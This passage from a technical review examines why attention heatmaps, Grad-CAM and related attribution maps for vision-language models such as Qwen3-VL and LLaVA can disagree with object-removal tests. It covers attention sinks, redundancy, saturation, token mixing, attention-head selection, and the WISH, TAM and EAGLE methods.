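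Sinks can easily make a heatmap uninformative, but Wen and colleagues' maps partly reversed the ranking of objects. Sinks on the background cannot directly reverse the ranking, because only objects get a score, but they could create ties. Suppose a sink gets 1,000 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, and two objects peak at 1.5 and 0.5 times that even share. If the software rescales the map so that the sink equals 1 and then stores it with 256 levels of brightness, both objects become zero. Ties move Kendall's tau towards zero, but not below it.

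A sink inside an object has a much larger effect. Sinks stay in nearly the same places from word to word, so a single one can set the object's maximum for the whole description. Suppose a photograph has four scored objects, one of them contains a sink that puts it first, and the map ranks the other three at random. The average tau then depends on where the sink is:

| Object that contains the sink | Average tau |
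|---|---|
| Most important | +0.50 |
| Second | +0.17 |
| Third | −0.17 |
| Least important | −0.50 |

If the sink is equally likely to fall in any of the four objects, these tau values average zero. Wen and colleagues found a tau of −0.335 for raw attention. To produce that, the sink would have to fall in the least important object in about two-thirds of photographs and outside all the objects in the rest. A randomly placed sink would fall more often in large objects, which also tend to matter more, so tau should be slightly positive.

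None of these studies measured how often sinks, or high attention of any kind, fall inside objects whose removal has little effect, so it is a conjecture that sinks cause the reversal. The AG-CAM results count somewhat against it. Sinks in Qwen3-VL have very short value vectors, so the gradients of the output with respect to their attention weights should be small, and AG-CAM should largely suppress them. But AG-CAM's tau was still clearly negative.

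Sinks might distort Grad-CAM more. If Grad-CAM uses the image tokens' vectors as its channels, the unusually large vectors of Qwen3-VL's sinks could produce bright spots even where the gradients are ordinary. This is also untested.

The border is a more plausible source of a reversal because its bias has a consistent direction. If photographers tend to put the main subject near the centre and minor objects end up at the edges, extra attention along the border would raise the scores of objects that matter less. The human boxes in Berger and colleagues' study fit this assumption about placement, but they mark evidence for answering questions, not objects that change a description. Recomputing tau without the border cells, and then with the key edit removing sinks, would test both explanations on the same photographs.

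The closest evidence of a reversal comes from *AnswerMap*, which tested Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, the model Wen and colleagues used. When the model pointed to a described object, its attention in the best layer was higher at that point than at a random place only 38 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The paper attributes this to sinks, but there are too few of them to explain the result. On a grid of 192 tokens, five sinks could lower the figure by less than three percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 percent on the same test, although Zhang and colleagues found strong sinks in models of both sizes.

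Something other than the sinks must therefore have lowered the object's rank. Zhang and colleagues provide a possible clue. In heads that give about 80 percent of their image attention to sinks, the target received about a tenth of what it would get if all image tokens shared the attention equally. The remaining 20 percent would give non-sink tokens about a fifth of an equal share on average, so the target received roughly half the average for non-sink tokens. But a few tokens with high attention could raise that average, so the target did not necessarily rank below most of the image.

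Deletion tests on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct also gave mixed results. In *AnswerMap*, covering the most-attended eighth of the image changed 18.8 percent of correct answers to questions about text in photographs, while covering a random region changed 8.2 percent. For questions about objects and their relations, the figures were 3.0 percent for the most-attended region and 4.5 percent for a random one. This model's attention therefore does not always favour regions with little effect.

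## Why a region's score and the effect of removing it can differ

Heatmaps and removal tests could rank objects differently even in a model without attention sinks. A removal test measures how much the output changes when one object is missing, and that change may be small if the same information is available elsewhere in the picture or in the text. Heatmaps can also mislead because a gradient can miss a large effect, and an image token can carry information about other parts of the image.

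### Two objects that suggest the same word

Suppose a photograph contains a fishing rod and a tackle box, and the model can infer fishing from either one.

| Objects in the photograph | Probability of "fishing" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Rod and tackle box | 0.95 | |
| Tackle box only | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Rod only | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Removing either object alone lowers the probability by 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.75. A heatmap that highlights both objects could correctly show what the model used and still fail a test that removes one object at a time.

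Redundancy can make the correlation negative. Suppose the picture also shows a boat, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.05. The boat then ranks first in the removal test but last in the heatmap, so two of the three pairs are in opposite orders and Kendall's tau is at most −0.33. Redundancy would push the average below zero, unlike randomly placed sinks, if the objects a model uses most tend to have substitutes in the same picture. That is plausible in photographs of an activity, where several objects can indicate the same activity. Wen and colleagues erased one object at a time, so their results cannot show how common redundancy was.

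An effect is overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on neural networks systematically misses such causes because it relies on the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. In that theory, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Lewis later noted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. If removing an object barely changes the model's output, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the object. Mueller writes about parts of a network, such as neurons and attention heads, but the argument applies equally to objects in a photograph.

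Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, measured a case similar to the rod and tackle box example. InternVL3.5-8B receives a photograph as a small overview and a set of enlarged tiles, so each object appears in two groups of image tokens. The researchers replaced the object's tokens with an average token in one group or both. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost when it had to name the object or draw a box around it.

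| Object's tokens replaced in | Naming | Locating |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles only | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Overview only | 9.5 | 36.4 |
| Both | 50.1 | 61.4 |

For naming, the two separate losses add up to 16.1 points, about a third of the loss from replacing both. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the two views as complementary rather than redundant. That fits the results for locating objects, where losing the overview alone causes a large drop in performance. For naming, either view alone is nearly enough, so single replacements greatly understate how much the model depends on the object's tokens. Erasing the object from the photograph removes it from both views, so it is a better test here than token replacement.

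### Saturation

Saturation particularly affects gradient-based maps. Suppose the model is choosing between "bird" and one alternative, and the logit for "bird" is 6 higher. The probability of "bird" is then 1 / (1 + e^−6), or 0.998. If the region showing the bird contributes 8 to that margin, erasing it lowers the margin to −2 and the probability to 0.12, a drop of 0.88.

The gradient of the probability p with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which is only 0.0025 at a margin of 6. Multiplying this by the margin's decrease of 8 gives a predicted drop in p of 0.02. The actual drop is more than 40 times larger because the probability curve is almost flat at a margin of 6, and the gradient measures only the slope at that point.

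Using the logit margin as the target removes this problem. The margin falls by 8 when the region is removed, and if the region's contribution is linear, the gradient predicts exactly that fall. The logit of "bird" alone also avoids the flat part of the curve, but it includes evidence that raises every word's logit equally. The log-probability has the same flat part, because its gradient with respect to the margin is 1 − p. This gradient again predicts a change of 0.02, but the log-probability falls by 2.1.

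This flattening does not change the ranking of regions within a single word's map, because it multiplies every region's gradient by the same factor. It causes problems when someone combines the maps of several words. The next table adds "small", a word that the model predicted with low confidence and to which the fishing rod contributes one logit.

| Word and region | Margin | Region's contribution | Drop in probability predicted by the gradient | Actual drop in probability | Change in margin predicted by the gradient |
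|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bird", the bird | 6 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 8 |
| "small", the rod | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1 |

If the maps explain probabilities and each object's score is its maximum over words, the rod scores 0.25 and the bird 0.02, although erasing the bird affects its word nearly four times as much as erasing the rod affects its own. Explaining log-probabilities gives the same wrong order, with 0.50 for the rod and 0.02 for the bird, while explaining logit margins puts the bird first.

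The choice of measure also matters in experiments that change a model's internal values and record the actual effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere, and recommends including a measure that is roughly linear in the logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of a fact's subject stood out more when the measure was probability than when it was the difference between two logits.

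Even with logits as the target, saturation inside the network can change the ranking of regions within a single map. Suppose an internal unit passes on its input up to a limit of 1, and a region gives it an input of 3. Slightly changing that input would not change the unit's output, so the gradient is zero, but removing the region lowers the output from 1 to 0. Another region that adds 0.2 through a route with no limit would have a higher gradient-based score but a smaller removal effect.

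*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT to deal with this. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value for a neutral reference input, so the region in the example gets credit for the whole difference of 1. The user has to choose the reference, much as an experimenter has to choose what replaces an erased object.

Raw attention maps use no gradients, so saturation cannot explain why their scores correlated negatively with the effect of removing objects in the study by Wen and colleagues. Saturation could have contributed to the results for Grad-CAM and AG-CAM.

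### Information that moves between image tokens

Because image tokens exchange information in the vision encoder, the meaning of a bright spot depends on how far information about an object spreads.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024), an early study of LLaVA-1.5, found that information about an object does not spread far from the object's own image tokens. The study replaced image tokens with an average token just before they entered the language model. Replacing an object's tokens and those next to them, about 33 on average, removed the object from 72 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned it. It also made 87 percent of the previously correct answers to questions such as "What is on the bed?" wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens affected 2 percent of descriptions and none of the answers.

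The tokens around the object mattered a good deal. When Neo and colleagues replaced only the object's own tokens, about 13 on average, the model no longer identified the object in a third of its descriptions and answers. Replacing a few background tokens with unusually long vectors, which some researchers had suspected of storing a summary of the whole image, had little effect. Replacing the 40 tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest had less effect than replacing the 33 around the object.

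Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) reached a very different result in *Where To Look?* They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, and corrupted the image with noise. They then restored the vector of a single token at a single layer of the vision encoder to its value for the intact image. The effect of restoring token t at layer l is

Γ(l, t) = (s_restored − s_corrupted) / (s_intact − s_corrupted)

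where s is the match score. A value of 1 means that this one vector recovered everything the noise had destroyed. Over 100 samples, the correlation between Γ and the token's overlap with the object in the phrase was only 0.062. In five larger VLMs, tested with two kinds of corruption and several random seeds, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. LLaVA-1.5, the model in the earlier study, scored about 0.05.

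The two studies changed different things, so both results can be true.

| | Neo and colleagues | Kumar S and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Intact | Corrupted |
| Change | Replace a group of tokens | Restore one token |
| Place | Input to the language model | One layer of the vision encoder |
| A large effect shows that | The group was necessary | One token was enough to recover much of the score |

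If 20 tokens each carry part of the evidence for a bird, replacing all 20 removes the bird from the model's output, but restoring any one of them may recover almost nothing. The group is necessary and no single token is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* stresses that replacing tokens and restoring them are not symmetric tests.

The choice of images also favours the earlier result. Neo and colleagues used simple photographs with a small object, and kept only those in which LLaVA no longer recognised the object once they covered it with noise. This excluded every picture in which LLaVA could still identify the object from its surroundings.

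*Where To Look?* measures overlap by intersection over union, which probably lowers its correlations, because a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues cite a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 to show that influential tokens need not be on the target, but this token could have been completely inside the box. Several other influential tokens had no overlap at all, so the finding does not depend entirely on the measure.

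The earlier study also contains evidence that information about an object reaches the answer indirectly. Using the same questions as before, Neo and colleagues stopped the final position from reading the object's tokens and their neighbours in any layer, and the model kept 67 percent of its performance. When they instead replaced those tokens before the language model received them, the model kept only 13 percent of its correct answers. Much of the information must therefore have passed through other positions first, such as the words of the question, and a raw attention map leaves out this indirect path.

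For some kinds of information, the background around an object matters more than the object's own tokens. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, showed models a row of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. They swapped the tokens of the outer squares with tokens from a second image, chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the position information changed. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but also swapping the tokens for the strips of background around them changed it to the other square's colour.

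Four other VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, behaved similarly. So a heatmap that highlighted the plain background next to a square could correctly show where the model got the information, even though a viewer would think the heatmap was wrong.

Tokens become less tied to their own place as the vision encoder processes them. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and colleagues divided the image into 16 blocks and compared the directions of the token vectors. In early layers, tokens resembled those in their own block more than those in other blocks, but by layer 23 this difference had almost disappeared. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) describe a related pattern in image classifiers, where patches first attend more strongly to other patches of the same object, but this preference weakens after the middle layers.

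Because of this mixing, a token can be important to the output even when the object at its position is not. Suppose a token on the fishing rod has picked up information about the bird beside it, and the language model gets its information about the bird from that token. The heatmap then highlights the rod. When an experimenter erases the rod from the image, the bird is still there, and the encoder puts the same information into the token at the rod's old position, which now covers water. The description barely changes, so the rod has a high score but a small removal effect, even though the model needed the token.

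### Context that fills the gap

A model can also use the rest of the scene to predict that an object is present. Lan and colleagues tested this with questions about whether an object was in the picture, choosing cases where it was. They blacked out the object's pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often four of the models still answered "yes".

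| Model | Intact | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline, which probably explains some of the "yes" answers in the third column. Blacking out the whole box hides the outline, but also some of the context. "Yes" may be a sensible guess in that case, since the object could be behind the box. Replacing the object removes that possibility because the picture shows something else in its place, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 63 percent of the time.

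Lan and colleagues also measured the decision margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), which fell with every edit but mostly stayed above zero. The edits therefore made "yes" less likely even when the answer didn't change. If the margin falls from 5 to 2, for example, the probability of "yes" falls only from 0.99 to 0.88, so counting answers will usually show no change. CSS is closer to counting answers than to measuring margins, because it uses only the text that the model writes.

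The model may rely on an object when it is present and use other evidence only when it is missing. Cui and colleagues observed such a backup inside VLMs. When they removed the information about the squares' order from the image tokens before the language model read them, accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33 percent expected from guessing. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, which indicates that the language model had worked out the order itself. The intact model depended mainly on the order information from the encoder, but a test that only removed this information would understate that dependence.

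The same could happen when Wen and colleagues erase the fishing rod and the model still describes fishing. The model may have used its attention to the rod to describe the original photograph, then relied on a pier or a bucket in the edited one. In that case, the heatmap reflects how the model processed the original, while the removal test also reflects what the model can do without the rod.

### Evidence that the model reads but does not use

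In the cases so far, the model used the object or the information at its tokens, and the removal test did not detect this. A model can also attend to a region without using what is there. This may explain some of the wrong answers in *Seeing but Not Believing*, where the deeper layers had focused on the right evidence. The questions were about text in photographs, receipts and other documents, and people had marked the part of each image containing the answer.

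The researchers used about 100 examples to find the 10 percent of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. In those layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a randomly chosen token inside the region received more attention than one outside it 85 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent when they averaged all layers. They then darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 73.4 to 78.4 percent for this model, and from 38.5 to 49.6 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, for which they used attention maps from a Qwen model.

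These gains do not prove that the model read the evidence correctly but failed to use it. Darkening the rest of the image also removes distractions, which could raise accuracy by itself. The model might also have attended to the right line of a receipt and misread a digit, in which case the region caused the wrong answer. Erasing the marked region when the answer is wrong would help separate these explanations. If the model still gave the same wrong answer, the region probably had little influence on it.

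Mueller's second argument is that one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. It does not follow that the hiker survives because of the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, an image region can change an attention head's output, and that output can affect the next word, yet removing the region can leave the word unchanged. This might happen because the region also supports a competing word equally. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, where a value in one layer can influence the output along many paths.

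The difference between a region's score and the effect of removing it is a particular problem for attention rollout, because rollout's weights are never negative. Two paths with opposite effects on the output both add to the region's score, so a region with many connections to the output can look important even when their effects cancel.

### Whether removal is a fair standard

Izadi and colleagues raise three objections to judging importance by editing the image. Deleting one patch underestimates its importance when other patches contain the same evidence. Showing one patch on a blank image removes the context needed to interpret it. Edited images may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change because the picture is unusual. They propose copying a patch's internal vectors from the original image into the model's processing of a blank one. These vectors already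 contain information from the patch's surroundings, which addresses the objection about context but makes it less clear which part of the picture affected the output. To limit this problem, they copy vectors only from the first two-thirds of the layers.

Redundancy is a reason to remove objects in combination as well as one at a time. In the fishing example, the first object removed lowers the probability by 0.02 and the second by 0.73. Averaging each object's effect over both orders of removal gives 0.375, its Shapley value. A photograph with four objects has 16 combinations, so the CSS procedure would need 80 descriptions instead of 25, and six objects would need 320. The main difficulty would be that a scene with four objects erased may look less natural than a scene with one erased.

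A check that takes less work would be to erase the two objects with the highest heatmap scores from one copy of the image and the two with the lowest from another. If erasing the highest-scoring pair changed the description more, even though removing objects one at a time had suggested the opposite, redundancy would be a likely cause of the negative correlations.

Removing a single object still shows whether the description would have been different without it, which is often what people want to know. In that case, a low score for the rod is correct if the tackle box would have led to the same sentence. The result applies to one edited scene, with water or grass in place of the rod, and a different background could change it. But any claim that an object made a difference involves a comparison with some alternative, and an edited photograph at least shows that alternative.

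The more serious mismatch is that CSS compares the meanings of several sampled descriptions, while a heatmap explains the words of one. Suppose the model writes "a white bird beside a fishing rod" for the original photograph and "a white bird beside some fishing gear" for the copy without the rod. The probability of "rod" might have fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, and a heatmap for that word would correctly highlight the rod. But the two sentences mean nearly the same thing, so the rod's CSS would be low.

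Sampling adds to the difference because each map is computed for one description, while CSS combines all the sampled descriptions. If the model mentions fishing in three of five descriptions and only the bird in the other two, a map for one of the first three may highlight the rod, and a map for one of the other two may not.

There are still good reasons to use CSS. A single description is partly the result of chance, and a user who asks what the model relied on to understand a scene usually cares more about the meaning than about whether it wrote "rod" or "gear". A heatmap describes the processing of the original image, so it has no editing errors, and it gives a separate result for every word. It can also mark two redundant objects as evidence. These advantages support using a heatmap as a record of where the model attended. Many people who publish heatmaps want to make the stronger claim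 that the output depended on the bright regions, and removing those regions is a reasonable way to test it.

Scoring each word of the original description again after removing object o would bring the two measures closer together:

Δ_t(o) = log p(w_t | original image, earlier words) − log p(w_t | image without o, earlier words)

This gives every object a removal effect for each word, which can be compared directly with that word's heatmap. In the example, the score for "rod" would be log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2, however little the meaning of the sentence changed. Earlier words can still make later ones predictable after an object is removed. "Fishing" makes "rod" easy to predict even without the rod in the image, so some of the rod's effect would appear at "fishing" instead. The scores of all the words add up to the drop in the log-probability of the whole sentence, which includes the effects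 at both "fishing" and "rod".

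## Attention heads and other maps chosen for their effect on the output

If most attention heads contribute little to an output word, an attention map averaged over all of them mostly shows attention that made little difference. Some researchers therefore pick out the heads that affect the output. Others build a map from the model's responses to altered images instead of from attention.

### Visual retrieval heads

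Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, looked for heads that find the object a phrase refers to. They gave VLMs a photograph and a phrase, and asked for a box around the matching object. People had already drawn the correct boxes, so the researchers knew which image tokens the model needed. The score of head h in layer l is

score(l, h) = mean over examples of (1/|Q|) Σ_{t in Q} Σ_{j in B} α(t, j)

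where Q is the set of tokens in the model's answer, B is the set of image tokens that overlap the correct box, and α(t, j) is the attention weight from t to j. A head scores 0.4 if it gives an average of 40 percent of its attention to the object while the model writes the answer.

This score measures only where a head attends. To test whether the model's output depends on these heads, Park and colleagues masked the 20 with the highest scores, about 2 percent of the total. On one set of photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B then drew the box correctly about 7 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent when they masked 20 random heads. It still produced correctly formatted boxes, but in the wrong place. Accuracy also fell sharply in the other ten VLMs they tested.

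Heads found this way also mattered for other tasks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking them lowered accuracy from 78 to 37 percent on questions about spatial relations and from 88 to 75 percent on counting. Masking random heads left accuracy at 76 and 90 percent. These results are better evidence than the drop on the box task, because Park and colleagues chose their formula from eight candidates by comparing how much masking hurt performance on that task.

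Averaging does not always hide such heads. In the examples Park and colleagues show, the average over all heads also highlighted the right object, and the highlight largely disappeared when they left out the retrieval heads. However, the model had to find a single named object in these examples, which is simpler than describing a scene.

### Heads found by changing what they look for

Gandikota and colleagues selected heads by their effect in the task with panels of shapes and letters. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on two images with different questions, then copied a head's query vector from the first run into the second at the position where the model answers. If that query determines which panel the model reads, the second run should output the letter from the panel that was correct in the first. They tried all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of runs, used 100 more pairs to decide how many heads to keep,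 and tested the final set on 500 new pairs.

They kept 32 heads, which they call gaze heads. *Gaze Heads* (2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, selected heads by their attention while the model described comic strips. The table compares the two sets on the letter task. In the second test, the heads read value vectors from the other image.

| Heads | Queries copied: answer moved to the other panel | Image values copied: answer became the other image's letter |
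|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen by effect | 74.0% | 93.7% |
| 100 chosen by attention | 64.2% | 50.0% |

The larger set included 23 of the 32 gaze heads, so selecting heads by their attention found many of the right ones. But the comparison favours the smaller set, because Gandikota and colleagues chose it using the same letter task. When they repeated the search for tasks that required reading a shape or a drawn object, they found partly different heads.

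Besides the gaze heads, the model has a second way to read the image. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads from reading it, 88.2 percent of answers stayed the same, because tokens between the shape's name and the answer position had also read the letter. When they blocked this second path as well, only 2.6 percent stayed the same. Switching off the gaze heads alone would have made them look unimportant, but they were nearly sufficient. The model kept 95.1 percent of its answers when only these 32 heads at the answer position and the heads at the shape's name could read the image.

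### Necessity, steering and random controls

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) compared two ways of testing a set of attention heads. Masking stops the heads from reading the image, to test whether the model needs those heads. Steering forces them to attend to a chosen region, to test whether they can change the answer.

They used attention to select 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, varying the type of question, the images and the positions whose attention they counted. Changing only the positions, for example from the words of the question to the last token of the prompt, typically replaced about half of the heads.

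To measure necessity, they asked multiple-choice questions about what a photograph showed. The Necessity Contrast Score (NCS) is

NCS = (drop in the right answer's probability on the matching photograph) − (the same drop on an unrelated photograph)

The table shows results for heads selected on ordinary photographs with requests such as "Find the truck."

| Heads masked | Where they were masked | NCS |
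|---|---|---|
| Selected by attention from the question's words | Everywhere | 0.126 |
| The same heads | Question and answer options only | 0.140 |
| The same heads | Last position only | 0.000 |
| Selected by attention from the last token | Everywhere | −0.002 |
| The 100 heads with the most attention to the image | Everywhere | −0.002 |
| Random heads from the same layers, average of 250 sets | Everywhere | −0.001 |

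Masking the 100 heads that attended most to the image hardly affected the model's performance. Masking the heads selected from the question's words impaired it, but only while the model processed the question and the options. A raw attention map for a short answer usually shows attention from the last position, where masking these heads had no effect. Consistent with this, most answers stayed the same when Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads.

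The result partly depends on the model. The heads selected from the question's words were also necessary in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but the effect was smaller. In Qwen3.5-9B, heads selected from the last token were about as necessary as the others. The type of answer may matter too. Park and colleagues found the most important heads by counting attention from the answer's tokens. Their models had to write a box, which took several tokens, while Kadir and Sonntag measured the probability of a single letter.

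In the steering test, none of the 12 selected sets of heads clearly outperformed random heads from the same layers. The score was the probability of the right answer when the heads attended to the correct picture in a grid, minus its probability when they attended to a wrong one. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Kadir and Sonntag used the standard strength from earlier work, which adds 10,000 to the matching scores of the chosen region before the softmax. This puts practically all of a head's attention on that region, even if the head normally ignores the image. A small trial with weaker steering suggested that some of the selected sets might do better than random ones at lower strengths.

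With so much variation, a single random set is a poor control. Kadir and Sonntag calculate the p-value as

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

where R is the number of random sets and b is the number that score at least as high as the selected set. With one random set, p cannot be lower than 0.5. With 20 it can reach 0.048, and with 250 it can reach 0.004. *Gaze Heads* compared its heads with one random set from layers 20 to 35, and Park and colleagues also used a single set. Neither matched the number of heads in each layer. *Gaze Heads* does report that its heads did much better than random heads under several other sampling rules. Kadir and Sonntag themselves used only one random set per comparison in their tests on five further models.

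### A necessary head can have a misleading map

Suppose a head gives the fishing rod a weight of 0.5 and the bird a weight of 0.2, but only the information from the bird helps predict the next word. Masking the head makes the word less likely, so the head matters, but its attention map is brightest on the rod, which has no effect on the word.

A narrower test blocks the heads from reading one region of the image but lets them read the rest. Kadir and Sonntag used grids of four photographs and blocked the selected heads from reading either the photograph that contained the answer or another one. For heads selected from the question's words, with requests such as "Find the truck", blocking the answer's photograph lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.33 to 0.38 more than blocking another photograph did. The largest possible difference was 0.72. For heads selected from the last token,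 the difference was at most 0.007.

This shows that the model needed certain heads to read the right photograph. It does not measure how important the photograph itself was, because other heads could read it and its information might have reached other tokens. Erasing an object from the image removes it from all these paths. An object can therefore be essential even if the model can do without any particular head that reads it.

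### Choosing heads for each word

Wahba and colleagues designed WISH (Word-Informed Selection of Heads) to choose a different set of heads for every generated word. It estimates how far a word's logit would fall if a head could not read a set R of image tokens:

Δ(R) ≈ Σ_{j in R} A_j (G_j − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ_{j in R} A_j)

Here A_j is the attention weight on token j, G_j is the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average gradient over all the tokens the head attends to. The formula subtracts Ḡ and divides by the remaining weight to account for the attention that moves to other tokens.

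In the earlier example, two patches had weights of 0.6 and 0.1 and gradients of 0.1 and 2.0, and the remaining weight had no effect. Ḡ is therefore 0.26. For the first patch, the formula gives 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.26) / 0.4 = −0.24, so blocking it would raise the logit by 0.24, as calculated earlier. For the second patch, it gives 0.1 × (2.0 − 0.26) / 0.9 = 0.19, so blocking it would lower the logit. A head's score includes only tokens with positive terms, so this head would score 0.19, all of it from the patch with less attention.

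WISH sorts the heads by score and keeps those before the point where the score curve flattens. For the word "sheep" in one caption by LLaVA-1.5, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. It then removes isolated spikes with a median filter and combines the positive gradients of these heads into a map. As in DEX-AR, the map itself leaves out the attention weights.

To check WISH's selection, Wahba and colleagues blocked the chosen heads from attending to the image. On photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, this reduced the average probability of an object's name to between 17 and 59 percent of its original value, depending on the model. Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by no more than about 4 percent. Blocking heads chosen for how much they attended to the object had at most 37 percent as much effect on the log-probability as blocking WISH's heads. A head that attends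 to the right object therefore doesn't necessarily help the model name it.

WISH has an advantage in that test because its score estimates the effect of blocking a head. Covering parts of the image is a more independent test, and the next table gives its results for Qwen3-VL-8B. For each dataset, both columns measure how improbable the original text becomes. Higher is better when the highest-ranked pixels are covered first, and lower is better when they are restored first to a blurred image.

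| Method | COCO captions: covered first | Restored first | ImageNet: covered first | Restored first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.18 | 1.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.10 | 1.27 | 0.30 | 1.66 |
| DEX-AR | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| Token Activation Map | 1.01 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| WISH | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.56 |

The table has no random ranking, so it does not show whether raw attention was better than chance. A separate comparison, on another set of photographs, tested how much the choice of heads helped. The average score across six models for covering the highest-ranked pixels (higher is better) was 2.21 with WISH's heads, which are the strongest ones, 1.76 with every head that had a positive score, and 1.05 with random heads.

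The shape of the attention remained a poor predictor of whether an answer was correct even when Mann and colleagues kept only the heads that contributed most to the answer's logit.

### The Token Activation Map and function words

The Token Activation Map (TAM) does not use attention weights. Li and colleagues first compute

A_t(p) = ReLU(h_p · w_t)

where h_p is the final-layer vector at image token p and w_t contains the weights that turn a vector into the logit for word t. They then apply the subtraction and filter described earlier. A bright place means that the vector there would give the word a high logit. It does not mean that the vector helped to produce the word, because final-layer vectors at image tokens cannot affect the model's output.

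TAM can still highlight regions that matter if the model used the same regions that resemble the word at the end of processing. How often it does so depends on the model. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* scored maps for object names in COCO captions on insertion (higher is better) and deletion (lower is better). TAM scored 0.58 on insertion and 0.32 on deletion in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but 0.39 and 0.42 in LLaVA-1.5, where its ranking was slightly worse than the reverse ranking.

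Li and colleagues' test gives higher scores to maps that are dark for function words, but Wahba and colleagues found evidence that this can penalise a correct map. In captions that mentioned several objects, they covered the region highlighted for a function word and measured the probability of the noun that word introduced. For all seven methods they tested, including raw attention, the noun became less likely on average than when they covered regions highlighted for other function words. When a model writes the "a" in "a horse", it may already be using the part of the image that shows the horse.

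This makes it harder to choose how to combine the maps for a whole description. Leaving out function words removes isolated spikes, but can also remove evidence about the next object. Covering the bright region and checking how this affects the following noun would help to distinguish the two.

### EAGLE's search for important regions

EAGLE, the method proposed in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, treats the VLM as a black box and searches for important regions by altering the image. It divides the picture into, for example, 64 regions of similar colour. For a set of regions S and a single word, the score is

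F(S) = p(word | only S visible) + 1 − p(word | everything except S visible)

The first term measures whether the regions are sufficient. The rest measures whether they are necessary. For several words, EAGLE adds up their scores.

Including sufficiency helps when two objects support the same word. In the earlier fishing example, the probability of "fishing" was 0.95 with both the rod and the tackle box, 0.93 with either one and 0.20 with neither. If the only other region is water, which has no effect, the water's score is 0.20 + 1 − 0.95 = 0.25, the same as for an empty set. The rod and the tackle box each score 0.93 + 1 − 0.93 = 1.00. Removing the rod alone would lower the probability by only 0.02, but its EAGLE score is still much higher than the water's.

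Testing every possible subset of the 64 regions would take far too long, so EAGLE uses a greedy search. It tries each region alone and keeps the best, then tries adding each of the others to it, and repeats this until it has ranked them all. This still requires scoring 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets, each with two altered images. The table gives results for whole captions by LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs. IGOS++ is another method that uses gradients.

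| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 15 seconds | 37 GB |
| IGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 36 seconds | 48 GB |
| EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 258 seconds | 16 GB |

LLaVA-CAM's insertion and deletion scores were nearly equal, so on average its ranking of regions was no better than the same ranking reversed. A random ranking would also be expected to give equal scores. Words that don't depend on the image could hide a difference, but both scores were 0.41 even on just the words whose own scores changed substantially without the image. On those words, EAGLE scored 0.53 for insertion and 0.28 for deletion.

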